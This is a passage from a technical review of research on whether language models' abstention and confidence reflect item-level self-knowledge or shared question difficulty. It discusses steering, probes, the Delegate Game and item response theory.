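A single model's record is also a noisy measure of which questions are hard for many models. Bao and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty tracks other models' failures. If confidence measures this shared difficulty better than GPT-4o's record does, part of the effect of shared difficulty will appear in the regression as an effect of confidence. Item response theory, which a later section explains, offers a better control.

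### What GPT-4o gained by abstaining

Abstaining on more than half the questions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the rest only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Of the 1,000 questions, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly, and declined 566. It had got 637 right when forced to answer. If its answers stayed the same, about 337 of the 566 questions it declined were ones it would have got right, or 60%. (The estimate is rough, because in 18% of cases the model's preferred answer changed between the phases.)

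GPT-4o could have used its confidence to choose much better which questions to decline. Kumaran and colleagues report that its confidence separated right from wrong answers on these questions with an AUROC of 0.75. If it had declined the 566 questions on which it was least confident, it would have been right on about 82% of the rest, assuming that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of the same width.

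Confidence predicted GPT-4o's choices better than the other predictors did, but it did not come close to determining them. The prompt may partly explain this. It instructed the model to abstain if it saw no "clearly correct answer" and suggested that some questions had none. A model could reasonably interpret this as an instruction to look for faulty questions rather than to judge whether it knows the answer.

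### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstention

Confidence and abstention could be correlated because something else causes both. So in the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues intervened directly using activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations while it runs. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because they needed access to its activations.

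To build the vector, the researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with the abstain option available. In 25 of them, the probability of Gemma's best answer was far above that of abstaining, and in the other 25 the two were close. They averaged Gemma's activations at the end of the prompt within each group, then subtracted the second group's average from the first's. Adding this vector to Gemma's activations should raise its confidence, and subtracting the vector should lower it.

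They steered Gemma towards low or high confidence on 500 other questions. It abstained on 66.5% of them at the strongest low-confidence setting, about 28% without steering, and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The steering vector had the most effect in the middle layers of the network, well before the model produced its output.

These figures leave little doubt that the vector controls abstention, but it less clearly represents confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues built it from the gap between answering and abstaining, so it may encode only a readiness to choose the abstain option. The average probability of abstaining was 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group. A later section describes internal features for known and unknown entities, which relate more directly to what a model has learned.

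The accuracy figures suggest that steering mostly shifted the threshold for answering. At the most cautious setting, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the boldest, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. That is about 20 correct answers per hundred questions at the first setting and 50 at the second, so the roughly 60 extra answers were right about half the time, not much below the 59.2% at the most cautious setting.

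Kumaran and colleagues also studied how the steering worked, using mediation analysis, which divides an intervention's effect among the intermediate changes it produces. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The confidence share was 71.0% when they controlled for GPT-4o's difficulty score and 70.5% when they used a score based on Gemma's own accuracy instead.

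These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers defined the shift in confidence as

(change in the probability of the best answer) − (change in the probability of abstaining).

But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than the best answer. The supposed intermediate step, a change in "confidence", is therefore a change in the same quantity that determines whether Gemma abstains. A vector that only raised the probability of abstaining would also appear to work mainly through "confidence".

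### Giving the model a threshold

The fourth phase changed the rule for abstaining rather than the model's activations. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to privately estimate the chance that its answer was correct and to abstain if that chance was below a stated threshold. They asked the same 1,000 questions at each threshold from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. Its confidence from the first phase and the stated threshold had effects of similar size on abstention, 1.09 and 1.03, while the retrieval score had an effect of 0.22 and difficulty only 0.05. GPT-4o combined information specific to the question with the threshold it had just been given, which a model that had learned a fixed list of question types to refuse would not do.

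But it did not treat the threshold as a probability. When its measured confidence was 80%, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Raising the threshold by ten points increased accuracy on the answered questions by only about one percentage point. Gemma barely responded to the original instructions. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

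### When the experimenter sets the difficulty

In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) controlled the difficulty of questions by varying the strength of the evidence, a method borrowed from research on animal perception. This meant they didn't have to estimate difficulty from a model's record. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images as well as text, two patches of random visual noise and asked which had the higher contrast. The question was easier when the difference in contrast was larger.

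The researchers measured confidence as the gap between the model's raw scores for "left" and "right", before the model converts them into probabilities. Images with the same contrast difference can produce different gaps because each contains new random noise, so the researchers can test whether confidence carries information beyond the difficulty they set.

Confidence predicted whether the model was right better than contrast did, with an AUROC of 0.907 compared with 0.864, and the two together reached 0.926. As the contrast difference grew, confidence rose on correct answers and fell on wrong ones, as it should if it reflects noisy evidence for the chosen answer. A large difference will mislead an observer only if noise pushes the evidence just past the dividing line, so mistakes on easy images should come with low confidence.

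To test abstention, Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen each image again along with its earlier answer. Qwen could pass the answer to a user or abstain, and the prompt told it to abstain if it didn't think the answer had a 60% chance of being correct. Confidence predicted its choice with an AUROC of 0.840, compared with 0.796 for the contrast difference. Using both raised the AUROC only to 0.843. Among images of similar difficulty, Qwen still abstained more often when its confidence was low, with an odds ratio of 2.38 (1 would mean no relationship).

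This is better evidence that a model uses its confidence than the second-phase result for GPT-4o, because the difficulty measure doesn't depend on any model's knowledge and the model makes its decision separately from its answer. The answers it chose to submit were 99.95% correct, up from 92.2% when it had to answer every question.

The model reached that accuracy by abstaining on 87.7% of the images, though its earlier answers on those images were right 91.2% of the time. A model that could estimate its chance of success, and followed the instruction, would have answered most of them. Kumaran and colleagues had chosen the 60% wording because looser prompts made the model answer almost everything and stricter ones made it abstain almost always. The model abstained more often when its confidence scores were lower, but it didn't treat those scores as probabilities of being right.

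The model's choices matched those of an ideal rule, which abstains whenever confidence is below a fixed cut-off, on 91.6% of the images. Much of that agreement could arise by chance, since two rules that each abstain at random on 87.7% of images would agree on about 78% of them.

Images with the same contrast can still differ in difficulty for models, since one pattern of noise may hide a contrast difference from every model while another makes it obvious. If Qwen's confidence reflected this shared difficulty, it would predict both success and abstention at a given contrast but reveal nothing about Qwen in particular. Researchers could check by trying to predict Qwen's abstentions from another model's confidence on the same images.

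Seeing a difference in contrast is also very different from remembering a fact. The same study included a memory task that asked Qwen which of two cities has more people. At a given population ratio, Qwen was still more likely to be right when it was more confident, but its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Kumaran and colleagues tested abstention only on the contrast task, so we can't infer from the 0.840 how well Qwen would decide when to decline a factual question.

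### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested a wider range of models on factual and scientific questions. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each question itself or hands it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. The model never has to rate its confidence, so it cannot succeed by imitating how people talk about being unsure.

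Handing a question to a teammate is similar to abstaining, because the model should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the rest. The difference is that the teammate may get the question right. Ackerman had already required every model to answer the same questions without a teammate. The study covered 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

The measure was a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two things after removing what other variables can predict. Ackerman controlled for each question's topic, answer type, length and share of non-alphabetic characters. For the science questions, Ackerman also controlled for human difficulty ratings. Ackerman asked the models with available output probabilities what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer to each question, and controlled for their estimates.

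With these controls, the correlation between getting a question right in the first test and choosing to answer it in the game was at most 0.3. Many models had a positive correlation on at least one of the four question sets, but few did on all four. Newer models generally did better.

Ackerman also measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the multiple-choice options in the first test. This quantity, called entropy, is high when the model is uncertain between several answers. The partial correlation between entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 in the best model.

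The two correlations nearly separate whether a model acts on its uncertainty from whether that uncertainty predicts its mistakes. The correlation with entropy measures only the first, while the correlation with correctness depends on both. A model could consistently act on its uncertainty and still delegate the wrong questions if that uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. This was often true of these models, where the probability of the top answer separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

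Judging by the squared correlations, correctness accounts for at most 9% of the variation in the decisions after the controls, and entropy for about 25% in the best case. The outside cues of difficulty, including the estimate of how many people would know the answer, often predicted the decisions at least as well as the model's own record or entropy did. The models also responded to some of the cues in the wrong direction. For example, several delegated more often on questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on those.

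Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone. The team did so on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

Ackerman's controls do more than most to rule out the use of question difficulty, but they measure mainly what people find hard. Li and colleagues found that difficulty for models and difficulty for students were only weakly related, so a model could pass Ackerman's test by recognising questions that models tend to fail and people don't. Ackerman also concedes that developers may have trained some models to know which types of question they are good or bad at, and that knowledge would be a learned profile. But the models did equally well on obscure facts, which Ackerman doubts developers would have prepared them for.

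The game also raises a problem for any test that lists "delegate" or "abstain" beside the possible answers. If a model spreads its probability thinly over four answers, a fifth option can win because no answer stands out. The model would then abstain when unsure without monitoring its own state in any meaningful sense. To check this, Ackerman ran a version in which the model chose only between answering and delegating, and models could still succeed.

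### Readiness to commit

In the contrast experiment, the model judged an answer it had already given. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) used the same arrangement for factual and scientific questions, and its conclusion fits poorly with the other two studies Kumaran led. Eight models answered questions and rated how likely their answers were to be correct. Later they chose whether to commit to each answer or replace it with "I don't know", a choice they had not been told about when they gave their ratings.

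Kumaran used each confidence measure to predict two things, whether the answer was right and whether the model would abstain. The gap between the two AUROCs shows which one the measure tracks better:

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness.

Kumaran found that the models' stated confidence predicted what they would do next better than it predicted whether they were right. The average gap was +0.16 for confidence stated in words or numbers, and about zero for confidence calculated from answer probabilities.

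Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating falls below some level, the rating will predict abstention almost perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remaining part of a rating on a ten-point verbal scale still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). The test assumes that answer probabilities capture nearly all the evidence about correctness that a stated rating contains. That seems reasonable for these models, because their answer probabilities predicted correctness much better than their stated ratings did.

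Kumaran looked for the same split inside Gemma 4 31B by training probes on its activations just after it had answered and before it saw the choice to commit or abstain. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the answer options, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Most of the information about the decision therefore appeared only after the model had read the options and answered, which is hard to explain if it based its decision only on the question's wording.

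The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 somewhat exaggerates the split. A model's decision depends on its own state and the next prompt, so its activations could in principle predict the decision almost perfectly. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, and no probe could detect a mistake that wasn't reflected in the activations. Kumaran also found that the two probes relied on almost perpendicular directions in the activations. This is consistent with two separate signals, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular too.

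In every combination of model and question set, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. But a model may act on an internal state that is specific to the question and still mostly reflects how willing it is to stand by an answer, rather than whether the answer is right.

The four-phase study includes a similar result for Gemma 3. In the phase with no abstain option, Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations just before it answered. The probe predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. After they accounted for the model's stated confidence and answer probabilities, the probe's remaining information about correctness predicted later abstention at about chance (AUROC 0.51). They conclude that the model does not use privileged information about correctness beyond what its confidence reflects.

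The same activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.75 after Kumaran and colleagues removed both kinds of confidence, the difficulty score, the retrieval score and the question embeddings. They do not know what the remaining information is. It could be a reaction to implausible options such as "Golden Gate", and any model reading the question could react the same way.

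## The case that self-knowledge depends on the subject matter

Training a model to abstain may teach it self-knowledge in some subjects and question difficulty in others. When a model is asked for a person's birthplace, its activations may show whether it has learned that fact, which another model's activations would not. Its chance of solving a mathematics problem may depend mostly on how hard the problem is, in which case another model's activations would predict its success just as well.

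In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that self-knowledge depends on the subject matter. They compared self-probes with peer probes, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not do. They used three open models of similar size, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and later added the larger Qwen-3-32B. These are ordinary instruction-following models, which the researchers did not train to abstain.

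The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH, with competition problems, and GSM1K, with school word problems). The researchers marked every model's answers, then trained probes to predict each model's marks. The self-probes and peer probes both used activations from the end of the question, before the model started to answer. Another probe used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into numbers and does not answer questions.

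All the probes learned from the target's marks, so a learned profile should give the self-probe little advantage.

Across all questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage over peer probes. Gemma's self-probe beat the best peer probe by about 0.02 AUROC on the factual sets, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models, which suggests that Gemma represents questions well in general.

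### How agreement between models hides self-knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues think this comparison was unfair to the self-probes, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

Suppose two models, a target and a peer, each get 60 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 50, both are wrong on 30, and each is right alone on 10. Suppose the peer's activations show perfectly whether the peer will be right, but nothing else about the target. A probe that predicts the target will be right whenever the peer will be is correct on 80 questions and has an AUROC of 0.79, higher than the roughly 0.75 that Gemma's self-probe scored on TriviaQA. The peer's self-knowledge can therefore substitute for the target's, and a probe on the peer can look as good as a probe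 on the target even if each model has private information about itself.

This could explain why Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. It explains less about the Approximate Question-side Effect, because the small encoder used for that measure stores few answers, so self-knowledge can contribute little to its predictions.

Choosing peers from different developers does not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and also probed the models' activations. Errors correlated between models at 0.25 for the stated verdicts and 0.28 for the probes. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models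 from the same family and still 0.26 for models from different families.

### Scoring only the disagreements

Ashuach and colleagues therefore rescored the probes for each pair of models on the disagreement subset, which contains only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. For TriviaQA, this left between 1,588 and 2,320 of the 10,000 questions, depending on the pair. The peer's result on these questions is always the opposite of the target's, so the two can no longer be mistaken for each other.

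The probes were still trained on all the questions. If they had been trained only on the disagreements, a peer probe could have learned to detect the peer's success and predict the opposite for the target. It would then have predicted the target's success very well without any information about the target.

Shared difficulty should also matter much less on these questions. Let the target's odds of being right be a × e and the peer's be b × e, where a and b stand for the models' abilities and e for how easy the question is. If their successes are otherwise independent, then

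(chance that only the target is right) / (chance that only the peer is right) = (a × e) / (b × e) = a / b.

The question's ease cancels out, so a probe that had learned only shared difficulty would score 0.5. This holds only roughly for real models.

The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus the best peer probe's AUROC on the disagreements. The first figure in each cell is an average over layers, and the figure in brackets is for the best layer.

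| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.023 (+0.056) | +0.034 (+0.081) | +0.025 (+0.035) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.032 (+0.065) | +0.018 (+0.030) | +0.020 (+0.042) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.016 (+0.033) | +0.015 (+0.039) | +0.015 (+0.031) |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.000 (+0.005) | +0.022 (+0.012) | +0.015 (+0.045) |

With only the three smaller models in the comparison, all nine of the self-probes' factual advantages were statistically significant. Adding Qwen-3-32B as a possible peer made the comparison harder for them. All nine layer-averaged advantages stayed positive, but two of the three on Mintaka were no longer significant.

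These advantages are small. Ashuach and colleagues also report each one as a share of the distance between the peer probe's score and a perfect score. Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50. The peer probe therefore scored about 0.50, no better than guessing, and the self-probe did only slightly better, at about 0.53. At the best layer, the same calculation gives scores of about 0.48 for the peer probe and 0.56 for the self-probe.

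Some of the disagreements between models may be marking errors. Ashuach and colleagues marked a factual answer correct if it contained an accepted answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) cites about 90% agreement between this kind of marking and human markers on TriviaQA. If two models always succeeded and failed together, but 10% of each model's marks were wrong at random, their marks would still differ on 18% of the questions, which is nearly the rate of disagreement Ashuach and colleagues found. Real marking errors probably overlap more than this, since a gap in the answer key affects both models. But errors that affect only one model fall in the disagreement subset and pull both probes' scores towards 0.5, so the real self-advantage may be larger than the measured one.

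### A handicap for the peer probe

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree may also exaggerate the self-probe's advantage. Across the full set, signs that the peer will be right also suggest that the target will be right, so the peer probe learns to use them to predict the target's success. These signs are misleading when the models disagree. In the example with 100 questions, using the peer's result as the prediction for the target scores 0.79 overall but zero on the 20 disagreements. A real peer probe relies only partly on these signs, so its score falls less, but the self-probe doesn't have this problem.

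A related objection is that disagreements may be borderline questions, on which activations are unusual in a way that happens to suit self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues reply that such a general shift should hurt both kinds of probe about equally, whereas the peer probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage.

The reply does not address the handicap, which would by itself make the peer probes fall further. The two falls also differ only modestly. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the published figures imply the best peer probe went from about 0.73 to 0.50 and the self-probe from about 0.75 to 0.53. Both lost nearly all their skill, which suggests most of it had come from patterns the models share.

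Even so, the handicap counts against the view that activations contain only information about the question. A peer probe can be misled in this way only if the peer's activations contain information specific to the peer's own success. The gap between the probes is therefore evidence of model-specific information in the target, the peer or both, but it may overstate how much the target has because it combines the two.

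Researchers could make the test fairer by adding a third model and using Qwen's activations to predict Gemma's results on the questions where Gemma and Llama disagree. Unlike Llama's results, Qwen's would not have to be the opposite of Gemma's on these questions.

The self-probe may also have used a better representation of the question, if each model most clearly represents the kinds of question it is good at. Qwen-3-32B partly addressed the need for a stronger observer, but the self-probe was always compared with the best single peer, and several peers combined might do better.

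### Where in the network the advantage appears

On the factual questions, the self-probe's advantage is near zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It becomes reliably positive about 25–40% of the way through the probed layers, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with the retrieval of facts from memory, which other research places in the middle layers. But the handicap could produce a similar pattern, because the peer's private information would also build up with depth and mislead the peer probe more.

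In another test, the researchers replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' lead over guessing on Mintaka, and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, so much of the signal comes from the people and things in the question. That signal could reflect how well the target knows them or how famous they are. The test did not include peer probes, which were needed to tell these apart.

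### Why mathematics might be different

In mathematics the self-probes had no advantage. On MATH, with 2,500 to 3,000 disagreements per pair, they scored between 0.004 and 0.011 below the best peer probe, averaged over layers. On GSM1K the peer probes did better at most layers, and at the best layers they led by 0.09 to 0.145 for the three smaller models. But GSM1K had only 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of those models, and taking the best of several peer probes makes a high peer score more likely by chance.

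The researchers selected mathematical and factual questions in the same way, so the handicap could have produced a gap in mathematics too, but it did not. The contrast between the subjects is therefore more convincing than the size of the factual advantage. The MATH figures also show that disagreement doesn't remove every common pattern. For Llama, they imply that both probes scored only about 0.4, so each tended to rank the questions in the wrong order.

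Before a model starts on a mathematics problem, there may be little for it to know about whether it will succeed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that success in reasoning depends on a series of steps whose outcomes may be hard to anticipate. The results of Lugoloobi and colleagues fit this idea. When they let GPT-OSS-20B reason for longer, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a simple probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at the longest setting, so some of the information was still there but harder to extract.

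Information about success may appear once the reasoning begins. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles, using only attempts that had not yet stated a conclusion. Given a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain this, because the question was the same. But the test used only 73 held-out pairs, and a similar test on school mathematics was inconclusive. A separate language model, fine-tuned to predict success from the same opening text, did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore available from the text alone, so the result is weak evidence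 of privileged access.

"Facts" and "mathematics" may also be the wrong categories. The trivia-trained probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, which did badly on multi-step word problems, scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" The important difference could be between recalling an answer and working one out in several steps. (Without peer probes, we can't tell whether the result on sums reflects self-knowledge or just the size of the numbers.)

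A probe trained on one subject often does badly on another. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that probes trained on MATH scored 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, while probes trained on ARC-Challenge itself scored 0.63 to 0.69.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a signal that does transfer between subjects. Lu asked four models whether they believed their own answers to mathematics problems and questions about film actors, and trained probes on correctness using activations from the end of the answer. In cases where a model confidently misjudged its answer, the probes usually ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The part of the signal associated with the model's own judgement transferred in both directions between the two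 subjects.

Lu's result suggests that a correctness probe may partly detect the model's opinion of its answer, and that this part depends less on the subject. It doesn't show that the activations lack information about correctness, because selecting cases where the model's judgement is mistaken penalises any probe that uses that judgement, much as selecting disagreements penalises a peer probe.

### What abstention training could make of the factual signal

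If the factual advantage is real, abstention training can use information that an observer lacks, at least for questions of recall. But the incentive to use it is weak, because the self-probes' lead across all the questions in a factual set was never more than about 0.02 on the layer average. A model that relied on patterns other models can also detect would lose little reward. For mathematics, the results suggest that a model deciding whether to abstain before it starts work would learn mainly what other models could also infer from the problem.

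*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* tests whether abstention training works as well with labels made from another model's knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat to decline TriviaQA questions it didn't know, labeling a question as known only if all ten of the model's sampled answers were right. They then repeated the training with labels based on answers from Mistral-7B or Baichuan2-7B. The share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly declined fell from 75% with its own labels to 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's. The researchers conclude that a model needs labels made from its own knowledge.

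Much of that fall occurred because Llama's threshold for abstaining shifted. Mistral and Baichuan knew fewer of the answers, so training on their labels made Llama decline more often. The last column below estimates how well each version separated known from unknown questions, assuming that its readiness to abstain follows two bell curves of equal width, one for known questions and one for unknown.

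| Source of labels | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 43% | 84% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 92% | 0.79 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 81% | 97% | 0.75 |

On this estimate, Llama learned to recognise its own gaps almost as well from Mistral's labels as from its own. This is consistent with the question-difficulty view, but the overlap in what the two models know confounds this experiment too. If Llama has an internal signal of what it knows, that signal will also predict much of what Mistral knows, so training on Mistral's labels could still teach Llama to use it.

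Kirin leaves open whether Ouro-RLTT itself uses such a signal. Using the probe to choose when to abstain raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 4.2 percentage points at 70% coverage, but the model did not make that choice. Steering the model along directions taken from probes did not improve its answers. Ashuach and colleagues likewise call their evidence correlational and suggest steering along the factual direction to see whether correctness changes. To learn whether a model trained to abstain relies on that direction, researchers would also have to test whether steering changes which questions it declines.

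## Removing shared difficulty with item response theory

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge, by lowering its confidence on questions it perceives as difficult. To test for self-knowledge, researchers have to compare questions that are equally hard for models in general. If the model they are studying still abstains more often on the ones it would get wrong, shared difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

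This comparison needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the target model. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from exam research, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same record of right and wrong answers. The share of other models that solve a question is another measure of its difficulty, but IRT also predicts how likely a model of a given ability is to get the question right.

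### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and predicts a correct answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each question:

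P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination measures how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If it is close to zero, every model has nearly the same chance of answering correctly. The table gives the predictions for two models and three questions.

| Question | Weaker model (θ = 0) | Stronger model (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (b = −1, a = 1) | 73% | 95% |
| Hard (b = 1, a = 1) | 27% | 73% |
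| Hard and sharply discriminating (b = 1, a = 3) | 5% | 95% |

To fit the item response model, a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the recorded answers most likely. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so researchers fix the zero point, for example by setting the average difficulty to zero. "Ability" here means only how well a language model does on this kind of question.

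IRT treats any difference between its prediction and the actual result as chance. For a language model, the difference may also arise because the model happened to learn an obscure fact or lacks an easy one. A model with item-level self-knowledge would have to detect these exceptions. Person-fit statistics, covered in the next section, measure them directly.

### Predicting abstention from difficulty and correctness

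Researchers first fit a and b for each question from the answers of a panel of other models. They then hold those values fixed and estimate the target's ability from its forced answers to a separate set of questions, which gives a predicted chance of success on every test question. They also record whether the target abstains on each test question when allowed to, and whether its forced answer is correct.

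The panel has to exclude the target. Otherwise the target's own result would affect the difficulty estimate, and controlling for difficulty would remove some of the self-knowledge the test is meant to measure. Bao and colleagues left the target out of their difficulty scores to avoid this kind of dependence.

The researchers can then fit a logistic regression:

log-odds of abstaining = β₀ + β₁ × a(θ − b) + β₂ × (forced answer correct).

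The quantity a(θ − b) is the log-odds of success that IRT predicts. The last term is 1 if the forced answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A negative β₁ means the target abstains less on questions that a model with its ability should get right. A negative β₂ means that, among questions with the same predicted chance of success, the target abstains less on those it would get right.

| What the target relies on | β₁ | β₂ | β₂ once the regression also controls for its profile |
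|---|---|---|---|
| Shared difficulty only | Negative | Zero | Zero |
| A learned profile | Usually negative | Negative | Zero |
| Item-level self-knowledge | Negative or zero | Negative | Negative |

The remaining coefficient, β₀, captures a threshold shift. Researchers can run the regression on the same model before and after abstention training. If the model has only become more cautious, β₀ should rise while the other two coefficients stay about the same. If training taught it shared difficulty, β₁ should become more negative. Training could also make the model follow an existing signal more consistently, which would increase the magnitudes of β₁ and β₂ in about the same proportion. Each run needs its own forced answers, because training can change what the model knows.

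Kumaran and colleagues ran a different regression, but their figures for GPT-4o allow a rough estimate of β₂ without the difficulty term. They gave GPT-4o the option to abstain but did not train it to do so. It abstained on about 337 of the 637 questions it had answered correctly when forced to answer, and on about 229 of the 363 it had answered incorrectly. The odds of abstaining were therefore 337/300 = 1.12 in the first group and 229/134 = 1.71 in the second. β₂ is the logarithm of their ratio, about −0.42. This suggests little self-knowledge even without controlling for shared difficulty, and adding that control would probably move β₂ closer to zero, since hard questions make both mistakes and abstention more likely.

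The regression also assumes that the log-odds of abstaining are linear in the predicted log-odds of success. A model might instead answer everything below some level of difficulty and nothing above it. A straight line would fit that pattern badly, and the coefficient on correctness could then reflect some of the effect of difficulty that the line missed. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a flexible curve or comparing questions within narrow bands of predicted success.

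### Why one ability is not enough

If IRT gives each model only one ability, a learned profile can look like self-knowledge. In the earlier chess example, IRT would predict the same low chance of success on every hard question. A model that answers the hard chess questions and abstains on the other hard ones will therefore have a strongly negative β₂, even though it can't tell which chess questions it will get right.

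One solution is to give each model several abilities. With two, the prediction becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where θ₁ and θ₂ might be abilities in recall and calculation, a₁ and a₂ indicate how much the question depends on each, and d sets how hard it is overall. Researchers can also fit a separate ability for each topic, or compare only questions on the same topic.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted a separate IRT model to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. To check whether one ability was enough within a subject, they looked for the patterns that explained the most variation in models' answers. In high school psychology, the main pattern explained 64% of the variation, nearly 13 times as much as the next. In abstract algebra, it explained only 26%, less than twice as much as the next. Even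 a narrow exam subject may therefore involve several abilities. Some of the difference between the two subjects could be noise, though, because 46 of the 100 algebra questions did not separate stronger models from weaker ones.

A more direct control is to train an outside predictor on the target's marks for other questions and add its prediction to the regression. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built such predictors from question embeddings. These classifiers can learn both shared difficulty and the target's profile. If β₂ stays negative with a strong predictor in the regression, the target's abstentions contain information that the predictor could not get from the question and the labels.

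Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, separated shared difficulty from each model's particular strengths and weaknesses, using models that take images as well as text. Before showing the test questions, they asked each model how accurately it would answer 11 kinds of visual question, such as reading text or counting objects. They then calculated how far its accuracy was above or below what other models' average accuracy would predict, and did the same for its predictions. The correlation between the two sets of differences measures the model's knowledge of its particular strengths and weaknesses.

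Shared difficulty, measured by the other models' average accuracy, identified which of two kinds of question was harder for the target model 94% of the time, compared with 52% for the target's own predictions. After removing shared difficulty, the correlation between the residuals averaged only 0.12 across 26 open models, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.28.

Kim and Moon then trained some of the models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on kinds of question that were not in the training. The models learned roughly how accurate they were overall, but picked the harder of two kinds only 48–68% of the time, while the other models' average accuracy identified it 94–96% of the time. Models trained to predict another model's accuracy did just as well at picking the harder kind. Although this training did not teach abstention, it shows that a model can learn its overall success rate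 without learning which kinds of question it is bad at. Such a model could set a sensible threshold for abstaining and still abstain on the wrong questions. The test was strict, though, because what a model learns about its accuracy on some kinds of question may not help it with others.

Once a model started answering, its answer probabilities contained model-specific information about its accuracy that its advance predictions had hardly reflected. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind and averaged the probabilities it gave to its chosen answers. After they removed what the other models' accuracy could predict, these averages had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's own accuracy, and the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. Kim and Moon did not test whether a model would use this information to abstain.

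### Holding difficulty constant with three peers

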